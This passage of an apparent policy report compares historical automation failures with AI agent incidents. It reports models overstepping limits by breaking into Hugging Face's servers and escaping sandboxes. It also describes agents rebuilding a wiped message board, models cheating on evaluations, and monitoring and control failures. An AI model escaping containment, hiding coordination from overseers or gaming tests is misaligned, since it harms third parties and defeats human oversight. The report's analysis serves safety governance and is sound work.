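Some technologies came under control before a disaster forced anyone to act. British engineers began working on automatic landing in 1945 because fog regularly closed London's airports. A pilot who cannot see the runway cannot correct a faulty landing system in the last few seconds of a landing, so the system had to be safe without human help. Bainbridge later called for the same in processes too fast for an operator to intervene.

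Britain's aviation regulator set a target of no more than one fatal accident caused by the system in ten million automatic landings, about ten times better than the record of human pilots at the time. Engineers could not have shown by testing alone that the system met this target. To be 95% confident, they would have needed about 30 million landings without a fatal failure, which would have taken 82 years at 1,000 landings a day.

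They relied on measured failure rates and independent channels instead. Suppose (with invented figures) that one control channel has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during the last stage of a landing. Alone it would be 1,000 times too dangerous. With three channels, two good ones can outvote a bad one, so the system fails only if at least two fail together:

3 × (1/10,000)² ≈ 1 in 33 million

This meets the target only if the channels fail independently. If one failure in 100 came from a cause that affects all three, such as a shared design error, the risk would be about one in a million, ten times the limit. AECL's estimate for the Therac-25 was not based on any such reasoning.

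Airlines also introduced the system in stages. In June 1965 a British Trident made the first automatic touchdown on a commercial passenger flight. For years pilots used the system in clear weather, when they could take over if it went wrong. Regulators permitted landings in thicker fog only as evidence accumulated, and routine landings in very poor visibility began in the early 1970s.

Three conditions made this possible. The regulator could block the system before anyone used it. The task was narrow and the same every time, so engineers could measure how accurately the aircraft touched down. Waiting for approval also did little harm, because an aircraft that could not land in fog could divert to another airport. None of these conditions guarantees safety by itself. The 737 MAX was also certified, but its safety case depended on an untested assumption about how fast pilots would react.

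### The Year 2000 problem: early control or wasted money?

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. A program could then calculate a negative age, reject a valid bank card or sort records in the wrong order. Programmers had left out the first two digits to save memory when it was expensive, and some had warned about the consequences since the 1970s. Most organisations began fixing their programs only in the second half of the 1990s, long after the first warnings but before the failures.

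Estimates of the worldwide cost of the Y2K problem ranged from $300 billion to $600 billion, including about $100 billion in the United States. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The American military could not process data from some spy satellites for several hours. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results in a test for the risk of Down's syndrome. Staff did not discover the fault until May.

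The quiet New Year could mean either that the repairs prevented serious failures or that there was never much to prevent. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the spending was unnecessary. Few serious problems occurred in countries that had prepared far less, such as Italy and Russia, or in the many small businesses and schools that had done nothing. He thought organisations should have concentrated on critical systems and repaired the rest only if they failed.

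The comparison between countries is good but imperfect evidence, because countries that spent less often depended less on computers. They also benefited from fixes that international software suppliers had already made for other customers. Engineers who moved the clocks forward in tests found faults in important systems, so the danger was real.

Quiggin's remedy still seems right for much of the spending. Repairing a system after it fails is sensible if the harm builds up slowly, staff notice the failure quickly and the repair is easy. A school's attendance records meet those conditions, but a power station's controls may not. An apparently minor calculation can also fall short of them, as in Sheffield, where nobody noticed the error for months.

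The Year 2000 computer problem was easier to control early than most hazards because people knew what the fault was and when it would occur. Owners could test for it by changing a computer's clock, and they would bear much of the cost of a failure. In 1998 Congress also gave companies some legal protection for sharing information about their readiness, so that fear of lawsuits would not deter them. Hospitals using the Therac-25 would have benefited from similar information sharing.

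Even so, many of the repairs were narrow. Programmers often kept two-digit years and had the program read low numbers as years in the 2000s and high numbers as years in the 1900s. A few programs used 2020 as the cutoff and failed that January.

Automatic landing and the Year 2000 work are open to the same objection as the eight failures, because this report includes them as examples of early control. They show that early control is possible under favourable conditions, but not how often it succeeds.

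### Do AI incidents recur after someone reports them?

Aviation's record inspired the AI Incident Database, which has collected public reports of harm from AI systems since 2018. Its founder, Sean McGregor, hoped that incident reports would make AI safer, as they had made airlines safer, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). It is still unknown whether this is happening.

The database calls an event a "variant" if its causes, harms and system features are similar to those of an incident already on record, according to *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025). The paper proposes a way to match new reports to old ones automatically. This could show that similar failures keep happening, but not whether they happen less often than they would have without the first report.

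To measure learning, researchers would need to know how much people use the systems. Steamboat deaths per year, for example, rose while travel was becoming much safer. If the use of AI agents grows tenfold and the number of incidents triples, the risk of each use has fallen by 70%. But the count also depends on how many incidents people report. Haunschild and Sullivan faced this problem with minor airline incidents, so they separately analysed accidents, which are harder to hide, and found much the same pattern. AI researchers could similarly concentrate on events that outsiders would notice anyway.

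Small numbers make the problem worse. Suppose ten incidents of one kind happen in the year before a report and five in the year after. If use stayed the same and nobody learned anything, chance would produce a drop at least that large about 15% of the time.

Information about the causes of AI incidents is also much less detailed than in aviation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that existing databases contain only what someone has published or volunteered, and that two of the main ones draw on news articles. One entry, about a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups, gives the cause as "distributional bias". By contrast, investigators of a 1997 accident at Southwest Airlines named six causes, from birds in an engine to missing crew training. If organisations learn from the variety of causes, a one-phrase explanation omits the most useful part of the record.

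Developers know far more about their own systems than outsiders do, and laws such as the EU AI Act have begun to require them to report serious incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cautions that collecting reports does not by itself produce learning or reduce risk, and says the analysis of AI incidents is still at an early stage. The Franklin Institute's work is a fair parallel, because its findings were available for years before Congress required boats to pass a proper boiler test.

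## What the cases share, where they differ and what to expect of AI deployment

The table compares the eight cases. Where a cell gives two figures, the right one depends on whose knowledge counts as detection. The last row covers the Hugging Face attack, where times are measured from the agents' first stray file on 20 April 2026.

| Case | Time to detect | Time to stop | Precursors | Who could stop it | Time to rule | Did the fix last? |
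| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Therac-25 | Just over 10 months | 10 months | Blown fuses on an older model | AECL and the FDA; hospitals, for their own machines | About 5 years | On this machine, apparently; a similar disaster followed in Spain |
| 2003 blackout | About 90 minutes | Nobody stopped it | Blackouts in 1965 and 1996; earlier alarm failures | FirstEnergy | 41 years 7 months from 1965 | Partly; another large blackout in 2011 |
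| 2010 crash | Automatic pause after 4½ minutes | 5 seconds for futures; longer for shares | The 1987 crash, which was slower | The futures exchange; nobody for all shares | 5 weeks | Only after revision |
| Knight Capital | Almost at once, without the cause | 45 minutes | A $7.5 million loss; 97 emails | Knight | Rule already in force | Unknown; Citigroup later had similar failures |
| Robodebt | None, or 18 months | 52 months, or nearly 3 years | Legal advice in 2014 | Ministers, officials and courts | Already unlawful; a narrow new rule after 11 years | Unknown |
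| 737 MAX | 9 days | 126 days | A slow test pilot in 2012 | Boeing and aviation authorities | 26 months | For MCAS, so far |
| CrowdStrike and Cloudflare | Unknown; 4 minutes | 78 minutes in all; nearly 3 hours | None known; for Cloudflare's later outages, its first | The two companies | No rule yet | Unknown; Cloudflare failed again after 17 days |
| AI agents | 68 or 90 days | 22 days, or 5½ hours to begin | Messages that staff saw in May | OpenAI | No rule yet | No; a research model got online again in September |

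In four cases (Knight Capital, Robodebt, the 737 MAX and Cloudflare), stopping the failure took longer than detecting it. The FAA needed nine days to recognise the fault in the MAX and another 126 to ground the fleet. Instant recognition would have shortened the dangerous period by 7%, while halving the time from recognition to grounding would have shortened it by 47%. An agreed rule about who stops the system and on what evidence would therefore have helped more in these cases than better monitoring. The AI case was different, since OpenAI probably took much longer to recognise the problem than to end it.

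### Where the cases differ

AI agents can cause both sudden losses like Knight's and widely dispersed harm like Robodebt's, and those two cases needed almost opposite remedies. An automatic limit would have stopped Knight's router in about a second. It would not have caught Robodebt, because each debt looked normal, but a check of 100 random cases would have exposed the problem. That kind of check would have been far too slow for Knight.

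The cases also differ in who bore the harm. Knight bore its own loss and had every reason to stop it but lacked the means. In the blackout, the MAX crashes and the CrowdStrike failure, most of the harm fell on outsiders. In the 2010 crash, many firms took sensible precautions that together removed the buyers, and no firm could have seen this from its own records. In *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI similarly reports that no single organisation or country sees enough AI incidents to identify every emerging pattern, a difficulty that hospitals with Therac-25s also had.

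Missing rules explain only some of these failures. Individual shares had no common trading pause in 2010, and the grid's standards were voluntary at the time of the blackout. But Knight believed it was complying with a binding rule, Boeing concluded that it had broken none, and Robodebt was unlawful from the start. A legislator who read only about the blackout would want a new rule and could overlook the need to enforce existing ones, which Robodebt shows.

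The seven older cases suggest six expectations about how a serious AI failure would unfold if one happened. The AI record that can test them is short and consists largely of one company's account of its own incidents, so even a good fit would support them only modestly.

### Warnings without a decision

Before a serious AI failure, someone will probably notice a warning sign that nobody with the authority to stop the system acts on. This happened to the lawyers who doubted Robodebt and the Boeing employees who asked about a single faulty sensor.

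Much of the OpenAI case fits the same pattern. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Can Say No?* that engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, the blogger thezvi quotes a journalist who said that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that nobody monitored by default. OpenAI has since conceded that early signs "could have triggered an earlier response", according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

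The alert of 27 June fits the expectation less well. If the on-call staff who let the run continue had the authority to stop it, the warning reached the right people and they misjudged it, so a better reporting channel would not have helped. In September, OpenAI paused training after it found that a model had gained internet access, which is clearer evidence against the expectation.

The expectation would be wrong if investigators with full access to the records often found no earlier sign. CrowdStrike's failure already appears to be such a case. Investigators would also have to count the alerts that led to nothing, because if a security team sees 500 similar alerts a year and one of them precedes a disaster, finding that one afterwards proves little about the team.

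### Failures between the model and the organisation

Serious failures will usually need both a system that behaves badly and an organisation that allows it to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Navigating AI Compliance, Part 1* sorts eleven compliance failures from other industries into three kinds. In institutional failures, leaders never committed the organisation to following the rules. In procedural failures, the training and procedures did not match the policy. In performance failures, the only kind that includes faults in the system itself, an employee did not follow the process or an automated system did not work as intended.

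Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, express a similar idea as a formula:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given a failure and the level of automation) × average severity of harm

More accurate models reduce the first term. Limited permissions, human approval and a working stop button reduce the second. The distinction is useful, but the paper misapplies it to Knight Capital. It treats Knight's $440 million loss as the expected loss, assumes a maximum loss of $500 million and a 90% chance that a failure causes harm, and concludes that each software release had about a 98% chance of failing. That probability cannot be calculated from a single loss, and a broker whose releases nearly always failed would not have stayed in business until 2012.

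The AI record offers considerable support for this expectation. The Claude and Gemini models that entered other companies' systems used internet access that testers had mistakenly left open, and Replit's agent could write to a live database because nobody had separated it from the test database. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the UN panel's finding that the Hugging Face attack exposed simultaneous failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response.

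But models from different companies show similar behaviour, which suggests that the surroundings are only part of the cause. Thezvi reports in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that, in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat 12.6% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 7.8%.

The expectation is hard to refute, because an organisation trains every model, so any failure can be blamed on an organisation. A fair test would put agents in a well-built environment, with solvable tasks and permissions that match them. If serious intrusions continued at about the same rate, the model would matter more than its surroundings. OpenAI's preliminary finding that such attacks became over 100 times rarer under product settings suggests that the surroundings matter more, though those settings may restrain the model as well as its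 environment.

### Narrow first fixes

The first repair will usually close the route the failure took. AECL altered a switch after the Hamilton overdose, and Knight corrected its disaster rehearsals. In July OpenAI rebuilt the package service and wiped the agents' message board, but the agents built another board within days of the tests restarting, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues.

When an organisation diagnoses a failure narrowly, its fix is often narrow too. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the attack mainly as a security problem, and later concluded that the models had used misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Misalignment is a conflict between the goal a system pursues and what its developers or users intended. A security team that finds a break-in looks for the vulnerability that allowed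 it, but someone who suspects misalignment also looks at the impossible tasks and the training that rewarded persistence.

thezvi makes the same criticism of OpenAI's response to an earlier case. The company had taken an internal model offline because it kept trying to leave its sandbox, then added defences and trained it to retain its instructions better. He argues that this did not address why the model behaved that way, and that nobody yet knows how to fix the training.

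Some responses have been broader, such as Replit's separation of databases and OpenAI's eventual move to offline training. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts for the same kind of fault and found three intrusions, and later a fourth. Users of the Therac-20 could have done a similar check when their fuses blew if someone had told them what to look for.

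A quick, narrow repair is a reasonable first step, but restarting the system because of it, as OpenAI did on 7 July, is a mistake. The expectation would be wrong if developers generally kept a system off until they had dealt with the wider cause, and if no related failure followed for a year or more. OpenAI's move to offline training is a good test, but the result will not be clear before late 2027.

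### Rules that wait for a disaster

Binding rules will usually come only after a conspicuous or repeated failure, though the AI record contradicts this expectation most clearly. California, New York and the EU all passed laws on the most capable models before the Hugging Face breach.

However, these laws barely address how to contain a model before its release, which is where the failure occurred. By early November, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida were all making inquiries, according to *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026). dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that 22 countries declared in September that AI must remain under human direction and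 control, and indicated that it needs an independent supervisory body. Such a declaration places no obligations on companies.

Less than four months without a new rule is weak evidence of delay. Congress took 26 months after the first MAX crash, and the SEC acted within five weeks in 2010 only because it already had the power. But waiting is risky. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes historical work on the years from 1944 to 1951, when governments seriously considered international control of nuclear technology. The proposals would normally have seemed extreme, and they failed as the Cold War set in. If a shock makes ambitious rules possible only briefly, legislators who miss the opportunity may have to wait for another shock.

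Resistance may also grow with investment, as Collingridge predicted. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing capacity in the eleven months to August 2026. They are more hopeful about oversight that starts voluntarily. They examined fifty older forms of oversight, including referees and second signatures, and found that almost all began as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. But their list includes only arrangements that survived, and leaves out voluntary rules that have been forgotten. The grid's standards also began as voluntary rules and took 39 years to become binding.

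A better expectation is that rules made in advance will not cover the form the failure takes. This expectation would be proved wrong if a regulator used an existing law to impose an enforceable order or a penalty for the July breach. The European Commission has the best chance of doing so, if it can show that the research exemption does not apply.

### Safeguards that cause failures

New controls will sometimes cause failures. Protective relays spread the 2003 blackout, and Cloudflare's programme to prevent outages caused an outage. OpenAI's package service was partly a safeguard, because it let agents install software without internet access, but the agents used it to reach the internet. Training against malicious instructions may have led an OpenAI agent to write scripts for copying email.

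A control can also do harm by encouraging people to take more risks. Hatz describes a model of competition between AI developers in which spending on safety can raise the total risk, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. Similarly, a company that trusts its monitors might run agents it would otherwise have kept switched off.

The evidence so far is thin, as no AI safeguard is known to have caused serious harm by itself. Some protections also add almost no complexity. For example, an offline computer has fewer parts that can fail than one with a filtered connection. Perrow's warning about the complexity that safeguards add is probably more relevant to controls that are themselves complicated systems, such as AI monitors that read other models' reasoning.

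The expectation that safeguards will sometimes cause failures is almost certain to come true, since any control fails occasionally. It is useful only if safeguards cause a noticeable share of serious incidents. To find out whether they do, developers would have to record both the failures their controls caused and the ones they prevented. If several years of these records showed that controls caused very few failures, Perrow's objection would be a poor reason to hold back on AI controls.

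### Dispersed harm last

Organisations will correct harm last when it falls lightly on many people. Britain's wrongful Horizon prosecutions continued for 16 years. By contrast, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its own servers three days after it ended. An agent's payment from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet went undiscovered from June until September, but this comparison is not quite fair because the payment was a much smaller event.

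Kroll and colleagues describe a clearer case. An American health-care model selected patients for extra care by using their past medical costs as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients spend much less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but did not see that their measure concealed it. As with Robodebt, nobody affected could have discovered the problem from one decision.

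Some AI medical devices have been recalled early, often with no matching problem report on file, which is evidence that governance can sometimes keep up with failures. These devices have a regulator and a formal recall process, which may be why small faults get attention. Most software that ranks job applicants or sets insurance prices has no regulator or formal recall process.

Databases do not record harm that nobody has noticed, so a shortage of examples would not count against this expectation. The expectation would be wrong if auditors randomly sampled automated decisions in welfare, hiring and insurance and found that organisations had already corrected most errors within weeks.

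### How AI differs from the earlier systems

Unlike a faulty relay, an AI system that pursues a goal may look for another route when engineers block the first one. The UN panel distinguishes a system that makes random mistakes from one that consistently pursues a goal conflicting with its users' intentions. Greater competence usually reduces random mistakes, but it can make the second kind of failure worse because the system gets better at pursuing the wrong goal.

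The number of agents also matters. Suppose each agent has a 0.1% chance (an invented figure) of finding a way out of its sandbox. If 1,200 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. If that agent can leave instructions for the rest, all of them have a way out. In Srivastava and Sah's formula, the chance that a failure causes harm depends on how the organisation deploys the system. With agents that search for weaknesses, that chance also depends on how capable and persistent they are, so an organisation can become less safe by upgrading its model and changing nothing else.

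Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, warn against reading human intentions into agents' messages, which are plausible text given the agents' training and context. The warning is sensible and applies to phrases such as "willing to sacrifice". But a sandbox has to contain agents regardless of what explains their behaviour, and agents that rebuild their message board are harder to contain than agents that do not.

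In the earlier cases, people worked around the controls. Steamboat captains chose lenient inspectors, Australian officials misled the Ombudsman, and Chinese investors hurried to sell before a trading halt. Controls designed for people who may evade them could therefore be a better model for AI agents than controls designed for broken machines. Controls against evasion include surprise checks, separation of duties, and records that the person under scrutiny cannot alter. The comparison has limits, because an organisation cannot dismiss or prosecute an agent as it can a dishonest official, and agents work much faster than officials.

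AI models are also more general than an automatic landing system. The same model may write software, advise patients and test computer security, so a good result in one use is weak evidence of how it will perform in the others, and a flaw in the model may appear in all of them. Kroll and colleagues add that calling such a model a single component hides the many parts, inputs and human choices that it combines.

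New versions of AI models arrive within months. AECL developed the Therac-25's software over many years, so an investigator in 1987 could still study the program that had injured patients in 1985. OpenAI was selling GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra that October. A rule that takes 26 months to write will be out of date if it describes a particular model. It can last longer if it describes the model's surroundings, for example by requiring developers to test dangerous abilities on computers with no outside connection. One advantage of fast replacement is that a developer can withdraw or correct a hosted model for all its users at once.

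Finally, developers hold most of the expertise. Barkett and colleagues explain that the knowledge needed to evaluate an advanced model comes from building one, so each year of progress widens the gap between a developer and any outside body. Boeing also knew more than its regulator, but the FAA had five decades of experience with the 737. Outsiders can still find problems. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did, and METR and Redwood found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. But Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that such evaluators can only look and warn, and have no power to stop anything.

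### Drift, ordinary failure or a new kind of risk

Barkett and colleagues think AI companies are drifting towards failure in the way Vaughan described. Competitors and governments press the companies to move quickly, and the companies treat good test scores and uneventful releases as evidence of safety. Their safety staff often have no say in the final decision. The companies also write and enforce the policies meant to restrain them. Each of the paper's historical cases mainly illustrates one or two of these mechanisms, while AI companies, though young, show all four at once.

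Barkett and colleagues concede that the departures of safety researchers and revisions of policy are consistent with drift but do not prove it, since both could also occur in companies that were learning under difficult conditions. OpenAI's conduct supports both readings. Restarting the tests in July, days after a break-in that it did not understand, looks like drift. Its later rule that staff must pause unless they can show an alarm is false is consistent with learning, because it was a response to new safety information. Barkett and colleagues want a similar rule for releases. A developer would need positive evidence of safety before each stage, and the people who can halt a release would not answer to the people who want to ship it.

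Kroll and colleagues find AI much less novel than its developers claim. They treat safety as a property of the whole system of people, incentives and machines, and they reject talk of risk "from AI" because it draws attention away from that system. The 737 MAX supports their view. By their account, Boeing argued that MCAS's success on a military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it on the MAX. But the tanker's version had safeguards that the MAX's lacked, so its record was little evidence of how MCAS would perform on the MAX. A good benchmark score is similarly weak evidence of how an AI system will perform in a different setting.

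In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also think that ordinary methods can work. They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform industry because factories had to reorganise around it. They expect AI to spread gradually for similar reasons, and think people can keep control of it by means such as limited access, monitoring and fail-safes. If they are right, regulators have more time than the pace of new models suggests. But slow adoption does little to protect companies whose servers a model can reach while its developer is still testing it. The attack on Hugging Face happened during an internal test, before any customer could decide whether to adopt the model.

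Tucker and colleagues go further and deny that OpenAI's system malfunctioned. They argue that it had a fixed goal and no legitimate way to reach it, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result, and that ordinary corporate liability is the remedy. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* accepts much of that description, conceding that the task invited hacking, that OpenAI had removed safeguards and that its test environment may have been badly built. But it draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that misalignment was always going to look like a system doing what it was told in a way nobody wanted.

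The two sides disagree mainly about whether good engineering and clear liability will still be enough when agents become more capable, and less about what happened. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI takes a middle position in its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It says the immediate lesson is that basic security practices were overlooked, but it is more concerned that agents may learn to plan around the safeguards.

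Events at OpenAI in the autumn offer evidence for both sides. The September escape began with a configuration error, as ordinary a failure as any in the earlier cases. But during the pause that followed, OpenAI's own agents found previously unknown flaws in defences the company had just strengthened. If developers with good security stop having such escapes, Kroll, Tucker and their colleagues will look right. If escapes continue through weaknesses that no competent engineer could have been expected to find, the case for treating AI as a new kind of hazard will be much stronger.

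### When failure is too costly a teacher

People can learn from failure only if they survive the early failures and can find out what went wrong. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that these conditions won't hold for an AI far more capable than humans. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, according to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. Barkett and colleagues make the weaker claim that a large enough AI failure might be impossible to recover from or too obscure to learn from.

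A small risk from each new generation of models can add up to a substantial one before a binding rule takes effect. Suppose that each generation carries a 1% chance of an unrecoverable failure and lasts four months (both figures are invented). If the rule takes five years, as it did after the Therac-25 accidents, 15 generations appear in that time, and the chance of at least one such failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14%. If it takes 26 months, as it did after the first 737 MAX crash, the chance is about 6%. If the true risk is one in a million per generation, the total is negligible in both cases, and ordinary learning from failures is good enough.

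Nobody knows the true figure. Prospect objects that journalists have accepted frightening estimates because they came from people who build the technology, and that the industry benefits from making its products sound powerful. That is a good reason to ask what Hubinger's number is based on, but it does not show that the number is wrong. The eight historical cases cannot settle the question either, because society recovered from all of them and would have no record of a failure it did not recover from.

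If AI systems can fail faster than organisations can govern them, history suggests that organisations should not rely on the usual cycle of accident, inquiry and new rules. Automatic landing is a better precedent, but its engineers could measure failure rates, and nobody yet knows how to do that for an AI agent's goals.

### Can analogies with older technologies support any of this?

Critics of historical analogy think AI is too different from older technologies for them to be a guide. They have made this case most fully against the comparison with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology that governments built first, while AI is a general-purpose technology that private companies develop. Inspectors can detect uranium more easily than software. AI also changes faster, and experts disagree about its dangers, whereas few people disputed the dangers of nuclear weapons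 after Hiroshima.

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. She accepts these differences but argues that many uses of the analogy do not need a close match. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence, for describing how the new situation differs, and it shows which policies failed and why. It also makes radical proposals respectable enough to discuss, because serious people once considered similar ones.

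This defence is right but limited, and Hatz's selection criteria made the review likely to find the analogy useful. Hatz searched for works that draw on the nuclear domain to make recommendations for AI, and excluded those that didn't examine a nuclear case in enough detail. People who think the comparison is worthless have little reason to write such a detailed study. An analogy can also help people imagine more possibilities and still be factually wrong.

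The eight automated systems resemble AI agents more than a bomb does, since each had software or automatic equipment, a supervising organisation and some means of stopping it. Drawing lessons from them is still open to two objections that Hatz takes from historians. First, events happen only once, so nobody can know what would have happened in 2003 if grid standards had been mandatory. Second, each episode is a sample of one, so historians are free to choose the features that seem to matter.

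Analogies are therefore better for suggesting what to look for than for showing that it will happen. The expectation that rules come late, for example, came from several industries and seemed well supported, yet legislators in three places acted before AI's most serious known incident. Such an expectation should count for less whenever it conflicts with good evidence about AI itself, which may arrive quickly. Hatz notes that researchers have already moved from comparing AI with the nuclear discoveries of the 1940s to comparing it with the later treaties and safety regulators, and suspects that the most relevant analogy may change faster than anyone can study it.
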